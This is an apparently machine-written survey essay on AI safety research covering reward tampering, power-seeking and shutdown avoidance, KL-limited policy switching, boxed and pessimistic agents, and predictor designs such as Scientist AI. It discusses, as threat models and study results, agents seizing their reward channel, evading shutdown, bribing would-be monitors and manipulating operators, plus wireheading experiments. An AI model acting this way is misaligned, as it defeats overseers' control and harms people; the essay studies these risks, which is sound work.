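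Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an imitator that uses Solomonoff's mixture of all programs. For any program that describes how the trusted people behave, a slightly longer program behaves identically until some event first happens, then switches to a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits, programs that switch must get at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the mixture's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and follow the plan with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta \ln 2$, however long the plan lasts. For example, if the switch adds 100 bits, the total divergence is at most 69 nats, or less than 0.0001 per word over a million words.

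The extra length depends mainly on the simplicity of the reward, the event and a number describing the agent's target. Adding up rewards takes a very short program. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

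Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play a student, and they tuned a second agent, based on the same model, to play the teacher. The agent earned a reward for each of the student's replies according to how positive it sounded. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 per conversation. With the limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more replies. The agent used most of its allowed divergence early to establish the silence, and continuing it then added almost none.

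With a KL allowance of 10, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the base model to the agent with the smaller allowance 85% of the time, and to the agent with the larger allowance 89%.

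The theorem shows that dangerous policies exist within the limit, but not that training will find them. It also applies to an ideal predictor that nobody can build, and the number describing the agent's target may take many bits to specify. The experiment supports only part of the argument, because it used a crude reward and the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Still, it shows that a real agent can use a modest KL allowance to switch permanently to simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Developers who track only the average divergence per word could miss the switch.

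Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which assigns each action its lowest probability under any plausible account of the trusted person. Suppose the probability of disconnecting the alarm is 0.02, 0.01 and 0 under three such accounts. The pessimistic imitator never disconnects the alarm, leaves it alone with probability 0.98, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.02. If the true account is among the plausible ones, any policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the trusted person.

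The requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a simple set of models for uses where mistakes could be catastrophic. An agent that only does what a person would do also gives up some of the advantages of superhuman ability.

### Where the goal is and what a designer can inspect

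A world-model planner's goal is separate from its predictor, so the operator can replace the goal photograph without retraining anything. The designer can also read the cost function and see how it scored each plan. Zholus and colleagues also trained a decoder that turns predicted representations back into video that people can watch. Dreamer 4 uses an explicit reward model during training, but its finished policy doesn't use that model or simulate the future when it acts.

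In a tuned language model, the reward has changed the same weights that make the predictions. A developer who still has the base model can recover some of it, because the formula for the best policy implies that

$$r(x) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + \beta\ln Z.$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, tuning multiplied the probability of one answer by 4.51 and that of the other by 0.61. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these figures is 2, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the difference in reward, 1. This method works only if training has reached the optimum. It shows which texts the tuning favoured, but not what effects the model predicts they will have or whether the model has come to pursue reward as a goal of its own.

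Wyeth (2026) argues in *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* that every approach to AI safety assumes an "access level", meaning what designers can see and change inside an agent. Some researchers assume they can draw a diagram of the agent's situation and incentives, which may give them a false sense of control over how the agent represents the world. Others study the fine details of how networks learn, but may not know which details they want. The AIXI framework suggests an intermediate level, at which designers have a predictor they can query but not see inside, an explicit reward, and a planner that uses both.

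Wyeth thinks the AIXI picture describes a language model fairly well before reinforcement learning, since developers can see the probability the model gives to every next word. Reinforcement learning then produces a policy that doesn't expose its planning. A capable policy must contain information about its environment, but developers can't directly see that information or how the policy uses it. The model may write out its reasoning, but the reward doesn't require that reasoning to be what determined the action. Wyeth concedes that the AIXI picture may therefore overestimate how much access designers will have. One reader objected that it also takes for granted that a trained system will adopt the intended goal.

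Wyeth responds by planning for the kinds of access that future methods might plausibly provide, such as a predictor that stays separate from the agent's goals. A developer could already run a search on top of an untuned predictor, which would keep the goal and the plan visible. But the search would exploit the predictor's errors, and seeing the plan might not reveal them. In Tian and colleagues' tests, for example, the predicted outcomes of the failed plans showed the agent reaching its goal.

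## What reward maximisers would do to keep their reward

Even a planner with a perfect predictor and an explicit reward would have to receive that reward through something physical, such as a sensor, a cable or a person at a keyboard. AIXI, which maximises the sum of its rewards, has an incentive to take over whatever delivers them. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne set out conditions under which other capable agents would do the same in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (2022). Their argument applies even if the reward measures exactly what people want.

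### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter retell their main example in an article for The Decoder. In it, a magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera records. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the first the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent's own computations. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on its best policy is to control what the camera records.

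The argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. A player dropped into one unfamiliar video game after another has to do this to score well.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
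4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work keeps the reward at 0.6 per step, and the test costs $c = 0.5$ in lost reward. The agent gives the proximal model probability $p$. If that model is right, controlling the camera will raise the reward by $g = 0.4$ in each of the $m$ steps that remain. The test is worthwhile if

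$$p\,g\,m > c.$$

With $p = 0.1$, thirteen remaining steps are enough. With $p$ at one in a million, the agent needs more than 1.25 million.

Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer and a program that evaluates the game. Under Solomonoff's prior, twenty extra bits would make $p$ about one in a million. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs few extra bits to describe the proximal model.

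One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent that putting paper in front of the camera doesn't count, for instance by pressing a button that cancels the reward. But the hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button" then fits the data as well as the distal model does. It is slightly more complex, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could increase that difference in complexity enough to matter.

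The last two assumptions make the experiment dangerous rather than merely odd. If people switch off any agent they catch tampering, and its reward then falls to zero, an agent that earns 0.6 honestly should seize the camera only if it has more than a 60% chance of getting away with it. An agent too weak to have that chance will behave well even if it already knows that its reward depends only on the camera, so good behaviour in weak agents is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

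An agent that has secured the maximum reward of 1 has no reason to stop there, because it can always slightly raise the probability of keeping that reward. Cohen and Hutter point out that asteroids, cosmic rays or people might still damage the camera, and that more energy can always reduce the risk. They conclude that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen also doubts that other reward maximisers could monitor the agent, because they would have a strong reason to accept an offer of maximal reward forever in return for keeping quiet.

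*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes this behaviour, called wireheading, from other kinds of reward hacking. When an agent exploits a badly chosen measure, the remedy is a better measure, but if it interferes with the measuring process, the system has to be designed so that the agent can't control its own reward signal. Cohen similarly dislikes the common term "specification gaming" because it suggests that more careful specification would solve the problem, when the box is already a perfect specification. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a simple case in which one tile of a grid lets the agent replace every reward with a number of about $10^{16}$, far more than it could earn by following the rules.

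### Counting the goals that favour power

The box argument concerns one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what agents with many different goals would do in the same environment.

Suppose a robot comes to a fork. The left path leads to one end state, where the robot must stay for good. The right path leads to a junction from which it can choose any of nine other end states. The robot's reward depends only on where it ends up. Each way of assigning the same ten different rewards to the ten end states gives the robot a different goal. Whatever the ten rewards are, the highest falls on the left-hand state in one-tenth of the assignments, so going right is best for nine-tenths of the goals.

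Turner and colleagues use this kind of shuffling to define "most". For any reward function, they consider all the versions that assign the same rewards to different states, and count how many favour each side. If the long-run outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many versions favour the larger side as the smaller. The proof pairs each version that favours the smaller side with the version in which the smaller side and its copy have swapped rewards. This second version favours the larger side, and no two versions are paired with the same one.

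They also define a state's POWER, which measures how well an agent starting there could do on average over many goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the discounted total reward of the best policy for reward function $R$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the left-hand end state has a POWER of 0.5. The junction has a POWER of 0.9, which is the average value of the highest of nine such numbers.

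How far ahead the robot looks makes a large difference. With the same random rewards, going right is best with probability

$$0.5 + 0.4\gamma.$$

A robot that maximises only its next reward has no tendency to go right, since the junction's own reward is as likely to be low as high. The probability of going right reaches nine in ten only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The theorem matters for safety because being switched off usually resembles the left-hand path, a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Turner and colleagues show that policies that maximise average reward therefore tend to avoid being caught immediately, even though most of the reward functions they count look nothing like the game's score.

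Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can see completely, and don't establish when an agent that seeks POWER would take it from others. Seeking POWER also isn't always optimal for most goals. In one of their examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two-thirds of random goals. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that policies be optimal. Their result depends instead on whether changing the goal can redirect the agent to other outcomes. At the fork, even a robot that tries a few plans at random and keeps the best one will usually end up on the right.

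### Whose goals does the count include?

Designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Thorstad (2024) calls this objection designer neutrality, and it is one of five in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. People want to know what will happen given the rewards designers actually choose. A designer who wants the robot to go left needs only one of the ten arrangements, and can put the highest reward on the left.

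I think this is right about the theorem, though it doesn't remove the worry. The count shows that a designer can't expect an agent to accept shutdown by default. How often designers would fail depends on the errors they make, which the theorem doesn't cover. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and say only that doing so may be hard.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: power may help an agent achieve many goals, agents may therefore be likely to pursue it, and they may pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A theorem about keeping options open supports at most a weak version of the second claim.

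Thorstad also finds it odd to imagine systems clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether a superintelligence that aimed only to cure cancer as fast as possible should give everyone tumours for its research. The model rejected the idea on sensible moral grounds. This is some evidence that language models won't misread instructions as grossly as older examples suggest. It is weaker evidence about what a system will pursue, because the agent in front of the magic box may understand what its designers wanted and still pursue something else. Thorstad treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate, and asks for an argument that future systems will lack one or the other.

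Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, whether money or a laboratory would give a robot more power depends on what the robot is trying to do. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are also the agents described by Cohen and Hutter's last two assumptions.

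Turner himself was harsher in a note added in 2023 to an earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the result correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and complained that it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

### Do trained agents want reward?

Turner now argues that a trained agent doesn't optimise reward. A training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations preceded it. When a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the robot may come to care about tidying up rather than about reward. Hear This Idea compares this to breeding from whichever dog in each litter performs best at a task. The dogs never learn that they are being selected.

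The arithmetic of a simple training method shows what Turner has in mind. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it earned more than average. In the simplest version, the expected push on an action's score, the number that determines how often the agent takes it, is

$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's current probability and $\bar r$ the average reward. Suppose a repair earns 1, and pressing the button that issues rewards would earn 10. If the agent presses the button once in a billion steps, the push towards it is about nine billionths. If it already presses the button half the time, the push is 2.25. Training can't strengthen a habit that the agent never tries, whereas AIXI would work out from its model that the button pays 10. Turner adds that an agent which cares about tidying and understands its training would leave the button alone, because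 pressing it would change what it cares about.

Cohen replies that an agent facing one new game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. It can then tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to. The interviewers bring up evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but didn't make that their main aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens, while a training algorithm with a world model can test a policy in imagined situations. These can include situations like the invention of sperm banks, which evolution had no time to prepare people for.

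Wyeth largely agrees with Cohen. Developers reward their systems on a very wide range of tasks, and he expects them to go on updating systems during long deployments. A system that had learned to pursue some stand-in for reward would have to keep pursuing it through many changes of setting in which it might no longer match the reward. He also asks why, if a system's goal could suddenly switch on some future date, its abilities wouldn't break down too.

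That last step seems weak to me. The system needs its abilities to pursue any goal at all, so a change of goal need not damage them. Broad training also removes a stand-in for reward only if the two diverge on some of the tasks. If a developer makes the reward channel secure, the agent can get reward in training only by doing the task. The training data are then consistent with both an agent that wants reward and one that wants to do the task, just as the agent's own data were consistent with both the box and the camera. If the channel isn't secure, training will favour the agent that exploits it.

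Turner has since conceded that his original argument overlooked language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Early training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward. Seth Herd, answering the question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, suggests that Turner's claim may hold for some systems but probably not for the advanced ones whose safety matters most. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that wanting reward is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and leads to well-rewarded behaviour without extra reasoning about means and ends. But the same is true of related goals, such as having one's current behaviour carry over into deployment. An agent with such a goal could behave like a reward seeker throughout training and differently afterwards.

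*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an experiment in which small agents, trained with the widely used policy-gradient method PPO, received a reward for relieving internal needs, with a provable cap on the total. In both tasks, the agents tampered with the signal and finished with their needs relieved but the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the experimenters checked. Capping the reward therefore didn't prevent wireheading. The agents weren't reward maximisers either, since they settled for a suboptimal policy. Turner may be right that training seldom produces a true reward maximiser, but trained agents may still tamper with their reward.

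### Reward as a message

AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth helped to start, studies variants of AIXI because its founders expect reinforcement learners to resemble AIXI more closely as they plan further ahead and keep learning, though they accept that this needs a more rigorous argument. A critic objects that AIXI solves the wrong problem, because developers use reward to tell a system what they want, and an agent that seizes the reward channel ignores what they are telling it. Developers now mostly train on separate episodes with a fairly secure reward channel, which makes it easy to judge what deserves reward. The critic expects them to move to longer and more open-ended training only if reward can still communicate what they want.

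On this view, the right model is an assistance game. A person and a machine both aim at whatever the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Suppose a factory's assistant is considering running a machine at double speed. It gives a probability of 0.7 to this being worth 4 to the owner and 0.3 to its costing the owner 6. Acting at once has an expected value of

$$0.7 \times 4 - 0.3 \times 6 = 1.$$

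The assistant has its own reason to leave the owner in charge. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner veto it, the expected value is $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$, because the owner will block the plan if it is harmful.

This reason depends on the assistant's uncertainty and on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, asking is worth $2.8 - 4.6e$, which falls below 1 when $e$ exceeds about 0.39. An assistant certain that the plan was good would lose by asking an owner who made any mistakes. The assistant also needs a theory of how the owner's choices reflect the owner's wishes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such a theory can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

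The person's messages also reach the assistant through a physical channel. Cohen imagines a chatbot that has learned to seek replies like "perfect, that's great" and realises that it could interfere with what its microphone picks up. A properly designed assistant would gain nothing by this, since a message it forged would be no evidence of what its owner wants. But this requires the assistant to have the right idea of who is speaking. If it treats the incoming words themselves as what matters, the camera problem returns. The critic replies that people know their senses are physical devices and still learn what others want. That shows it is possible, at least for people, but does not show which prior or training would lead a machine to do the same.

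*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) builds a related idea into a reward-based agent, which uses reward as evidence about a utility function and tries to maximise that function. An agent that judged its plans by the beliefs it would hold afterwards might still feed itself evidence that an easily satisfied utility function was the true one, so Everitt and Hutter also restrict which actions the agent may take. They state the restriction in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so designers don't have to list every action that counts as wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) later analyses such problems with causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions can affect its reward.

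### Shortening the horizon

A simpler remedy is to make $m$ small, since the agent tests the camera only if $p\,g\,m > c$. With the earlier numbers and $p = 0.1$, an agent that cares about only its next ten rewards has nothing to gain from the test. Such an agent is called myopic. It can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because how much past experience it uses doesn't depend on how many future rewards it cares about.

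A designer who gives an agent a short horizon has to consider how long the agent would need to break the clock, as well as how long it would need to seize power. Cohen gives the example of an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour but could break the clock within an hour and a half. If the clock never signals that the hour is over, the agent's horizon never ends.

Cohen's answer, developed with Hutter and Badri Vellambi, is to enclose the agent in a room with the operator who rewards it. The design is called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". The agent can only display text to the operator, who asks questions and rewards useful answers. It cares only about rewards in the current episode, which ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect them. If sensors detect that information might be leaking out, they end the episode early. The design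 is meant to make the fifth assumption false, because no action available to the agent would give it power over the outside world before the episode ends.

The agent might still flatter or manipulate the operator to get reward. Cohen accepts this because the agent would have no reason to make the operator do anything after leaving, and developers could experiment with a flattering agent until it became more useful. The protection depends on the engineering, and it limits what the agent can do. The agent can contribute only what one person in a sealed room can understand, so it couldn't run a factory or respond to an emergency. A competitor who allowed a longer horizon would have a more useful system. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

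### Assuming the worst

A pessimistic agent can keep a long horizon. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the agent considers every model of the world that remains reasonably plausible, and values each plan by the lowest reward that any of them predicts. Suppose that in the magic-box example the world would deteriorate if the agent stopped working on it and covered the camera with a permanent "1":

| Plan | Average reward under the distal model | Average reward under the proximal model | Worst case |
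|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cover the camera | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

An ordinary maximiser covers the camera as soon as it assigns the proximal model a probability above one half. The pessimist keeps working instead. It doesn't run the test with the paper either, because under the distal model the test reduces reward by 0.5 and brings no later gain, however many steps remain.

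The agent might still learn the truth by accident, for example if someone walked in front of the camera. Cohen relies on a more general effect. If the agent considers enough models, at least one will predict that any radically new course of action turns out badly. Killing everyone would be radically new, so the agent avoids it without anyone having to forbid it explicitly.

If the true model is among those the agent considers, a plan's real expected reward is by definition at least as high as its worst case across those models, so an agent that chooses a plan with a worst case of 0.6 can expect at least 0.6. This guarantee fails if the true model is missing. It also covers only reward, so it protects people only to the extent that the harms they fear are new, because the agent has no special reason to avoid a harm that has happened before without lowering its reward.

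This caution may keep the agent from ever discovering anything better than what it already does. The agent with a dogmatic prior, which repaired its machine every morning because it expected disaster otherwise, had the same problem, but here the designer creates it on purpose. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place. If the mentor skips a repair and nothing terrible happens, the agent trusts the models that predicted a disaster less, and it can skip repairs too. The mentor takes the risks of exploration, and the agent becomes no more cautious than the mentor. Designers must also decide how many models the agent should take seriously, because it may miss the one that predicts the danger if it considers too few and will leave nearly everything to the mentor if it considers too many.

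## Predictors without goals of their own

A pessimistic agent still maximises reward, and its designers rely on its caution to restrain it. Another proposal is to build a system that only predicts, and to leave the choice of actions to people or programs that people can read. This proposal faces two main difficulties. Good prediction may itself require planning, and a forecast can change what it forecasts.

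### The Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their version of this proposal Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that would explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Bengio and colleagues foresee using it to speed up scientific research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more capable AI safely.

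Considering several theories matters most when checking whether an action is safe. Suppose an agent proposes to run a machine at double speed. One theory, with probability 0.9, implies no risk of injury, and another, with probability 0.1, implies a 20% risk. The overall risk is 2%, so a check with a 1% limit blocks the action, even though the more probable theory implies that it is safe.

A language model learns to predict what people write, including their flattery and their mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate what people say from what is true by rewriting the training data. Direct measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs go in as facts, and everything else goes in as a claim someone made, with a source and a date. If an operator reports a fault in a machine, the data includes as a fact that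 the operator made the report, but whether the machine was faulty remains an unknown that may help to explain the report. The trained system, called the Predictor, takes a statement such as "the machine was faulty" and returns the probability that it is true, which should not depend on what people would prefer to hear.

Training might not preserve this separation. Outside science, nearly all the data consists of reports, so the Predictor could learn to treat "X is true" as if it meant "people say X". Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor explanations based on real facts, because one fact can explain many reports from different sources, but they present this as an assumption to test.

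They specify what the rewriting of the data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train both parts from scratch, which departs from the usual way of building advanced models. LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing Scientist AI, lists among its research one experimental paper, on whether ordinary language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system. The immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models.

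### Does good prediction require planning?

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the difference between prediction and steering makes it possible to build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. They argue that predicting the physical world sometimes takes new theories, which in turn take experiments. Someone building the apparatus may have to change course halfway through, after realising that it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is a form of steering, because it takes strategy.

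Bengio and colleagues reply that people can do this work instead of the Predictor, or an explicit program around it, which they call the scaffold, can do it. The Predictor's probabilities help them choose experiments. In the faulty-machine example, the operator's initial uncertainty has an entropy of 0.50. An inspection would remove all of it, and reading the alarm would remove 0.25 on average. A few lines of code can calculate these figures and recommend an experiment. If the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets, the people building it can add that fact and ask again.

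This arrangement would probably be slower than an agent that ran its own experiments. The reply also works less well for choosing thoughts. The design's Explainer, a learned network, proposes hypotheses for the Predictor to consider, which is the kind of steering Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Bengio and colleagues would train such components only to reduce the Predictor's error on a fixed set of data, never to bring about effects in the world. That limits what training rewards, but a network that had learned to plan a long proof might still use the same skill for something else. But the objection shows only that a strong predictor must do some planning, not that its plans would aim at anything beyond answering the question.

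### Forecasts that change their outcome

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to forecast the result correctly. The player can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the forecast come true. A forecaster that isn't playing can also influence the result if people act on its forecasts.

Suppose a bank's depositors read a forecast of whether the bank will fail this year. If the forecast is 5%, they leave their money where it is, and the bank fails with probability 5%. If it is 50%, enough of them withdraw their savings to make the probability 50%, and if it is 95%, there is a run on the bank that makes it 95%. Each forecast is correct once somebody announces it. The expected logarithmic score of a correct forecast $q$ is

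$$q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q),$$

which is −0.20 for 5%, −0.69 for 50% and −0.20 for 95%. A predictor that takes its influence into account will therefore avoid the middle forecast and push the bank towards either safety or ruin. It has no stake in the bank, but extreme probabilities make the outcome easier to predict.

Influence can also make the best-scoring forecast wrong. Suppose that for another bank, a forecast of $q$ makes the probability of failure $f(q) = 0.1 + 0.5q$. The only correct forecast is 20%. At a correct forecast, the slope of the expected score is

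$$f'(q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is −0.69 here, so a slightly lower forecast earns a higher score. The best score comes from a forecast of about 5.4%, after which the bank fails with probability 12.7%. The predictor loses some accuracy, but the outcome becomes more predictable, and its average surprise falls from 0.50 to 0.42. Proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

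Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors proved in 2023 that when a forecast influences the outcome, the forecast with the highest expected score generally doesn't match the forecaster's own beliefs. For yes-or-no questions, scoring rules can bring that forecast as close as we like to a correct one, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. They proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers.

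Even where a better scoring rule exists, it doesn't stop the predictor from steering the outcome. Any strictly convex function $G$ defines a strictly proper rule under which a correct forecast $q$ scores $G(q)$ on average. With $G(q) = e^{50q}$, the forecast with the highest expected score for the second bank is 22%, and the bank then fails with probability 21%. But this rule gives correct forecasts higher scores when failure is more likely, so at the first bank the predictor would announce 95%.

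### Taking away the incentive

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which gains nothing from influencing people. Before anyone reads an answer, a random device erases it with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the oracle earns a score only when this happens. If $p_0$ is the probability that the bank will fail when nobody reads the forecast, the expected score is

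$$\varepsilon\,\big[p_0\ln q + (1-p_0)\ln(1-q)\big].$$

The best answer is $q = p_0$, whatever the depositors would have done on reading it.

However, this answer predicts what would happen if nobody saw it. If the second bank would fail with probability 0.1 without a forecast, publishing "10%" raises the probability to 0.15. The designers also can measure the oracle's accuracy only on the few questions whose answers the device erases. Erasing an answer doesn't help if people read the same forecast from a copy of the oracle, because that forecast still affects the outcome.

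Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design lets the oracle choose only from a short list of answers, which prevents it from writing a persuasive message. But a list of three forecasts was enough to cause a run on the bank. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest asking Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. This needs no random erasures, but the answers have the same limitation as the counterfactual oracle's.

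Another remedy is to ignore the influence of predictions on outcomes during training. The developer treats past outcomes as fixed data and rewards the predictor only for matching them. LawZero uses the term "consequence-invariance" for the requirement that the training signal not depend on the effects of the predictor's outputs. Under this requirement, the predictor has no incentive to give a false forecast for the sake of its effects.

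But this doesn't determine which of several correct forecasts the predictor will settle on. Suppose a forecast of $q$ gives the first bank a failure probability of $2q - 0.5$, limited to between 0.05 and 0.95. If the predictor starts at 45%, the true probability becomes 40%. Retraining on the outcomes lowers the forecast to 40%, and further rounds take it to 30%, 10% and finally 5%. If it starts at 55%, the forecasts climb through 60%, 70% and 90% to 95%. The training favoured neither result, so the small difference in the first forecast decided whether the bank was likely to fail.

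Bengio and colleagues therefore have the scaffold make this choice. The Predictor learns to answer questions like "how likely is the bank to fail if we announce 5%?" The scaffold finds forecasts that would remain correct once announced and chooses among them by explicit rules, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, it would announce 5%. The choice still influences whether the bank fails, but people can read the rule and object to it.

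Sometimes no forecast is correct. Suppose the government lends the bank money if the forecast is above 30%, and the loan cuts the bank's chance of failure from 40% to 10%. The scaffold then releases the forecast with roughly the smallest error, in this case a forecast of 30%.

Bengio and colleagues also try to express the absence of preferences as a mathematical symmetry. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 for an upward move comes true. A predictor could drive the number towards 10 without being wrong, by forecasting 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. The symmetry requires opposite forecasts at opposite positions. If the forecast is 3/4 at 5, it must be 1/4 at −5, but a predictor aiming for 10 would need 3/4 at both. This rules out steering towards 10, but not towards zero, because zero is its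 own mirror image. How much protection the condition gives in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

### Predicting by overwriting

A predictor that can act can make its forecasts come true by changing its surroundings, as well as by moving somewhere predictable, like an animal that stays in a dark room. Suppose an agent's score depends only on how well it predicts whether a machine will be faulty tonight. It can inspect the machine and report what it finds, repair it and predict that it will be sound, or wreck it and predict that it will be faulty. All three plans reduce its surprise to zero, but if it repairs or wrecks the machine without inspecting it, it doesn't learn whether the machine was faulty to begin with.

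Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that an agent can predict perfectly in this way while knowing nothing about the original state, however much there was to know. Let $Q$ be the original state, $V$ the final state that the agent predicts, and $M$ the contents of its memory. The mutual information $I(Q;M)$ measures how much the memory reveals about the original state. If the agent predicts $V$ perfectly, then

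$$I(Q;M) \ge I(Q;V).$$

The agent must know at least as much about the original state as the final state still reveals. Suppose a machine has one of sixteen equally likely faults. If the agent leaves the machine alone, the final state reveals all four bits of information about the fault, so the agent must know which fault it is. If the agent replaces the machine, the final state reveals nothing about the old fault, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about that fault.

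Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can determine. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. Csaky shows that high empowerment doesn't produce knowledge either, because an agent may control many light switches that have nothing to do with the fault.

In a small test, an agent could predict four hidden bits equally well by inspecting them or by overwriting them. The agent that minimised its prediction error overwrote them, and could then name the original state only one time in sixteen. An agent whose objective included learning the original state always named it correctly. So a developer who wants a predictor to understand something has to test it on the original state as well as on the outcome it may have changed.

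Csaky adds that a language agent could make a user's answers predictable by forcing the user into a narrow set of options, without working out what the user wants. A Predictor that can return only probabilities has no such direct control and can change an outcome only through people who react to its forecasts, as the depositors did.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training might produce a harmful predictor by accident even if it never rewards influence. Scientist AI guards against this by checking each answer before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working. The scaffold then gets estimates of the chance of harm if it releases this figure and if it doesn't. The chance of harm after release is 30%, so the system declines to answer.

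Bengio and colleagues measure the added risk by the change in log-odds. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the increase would be

$$\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} = 3.75.$$

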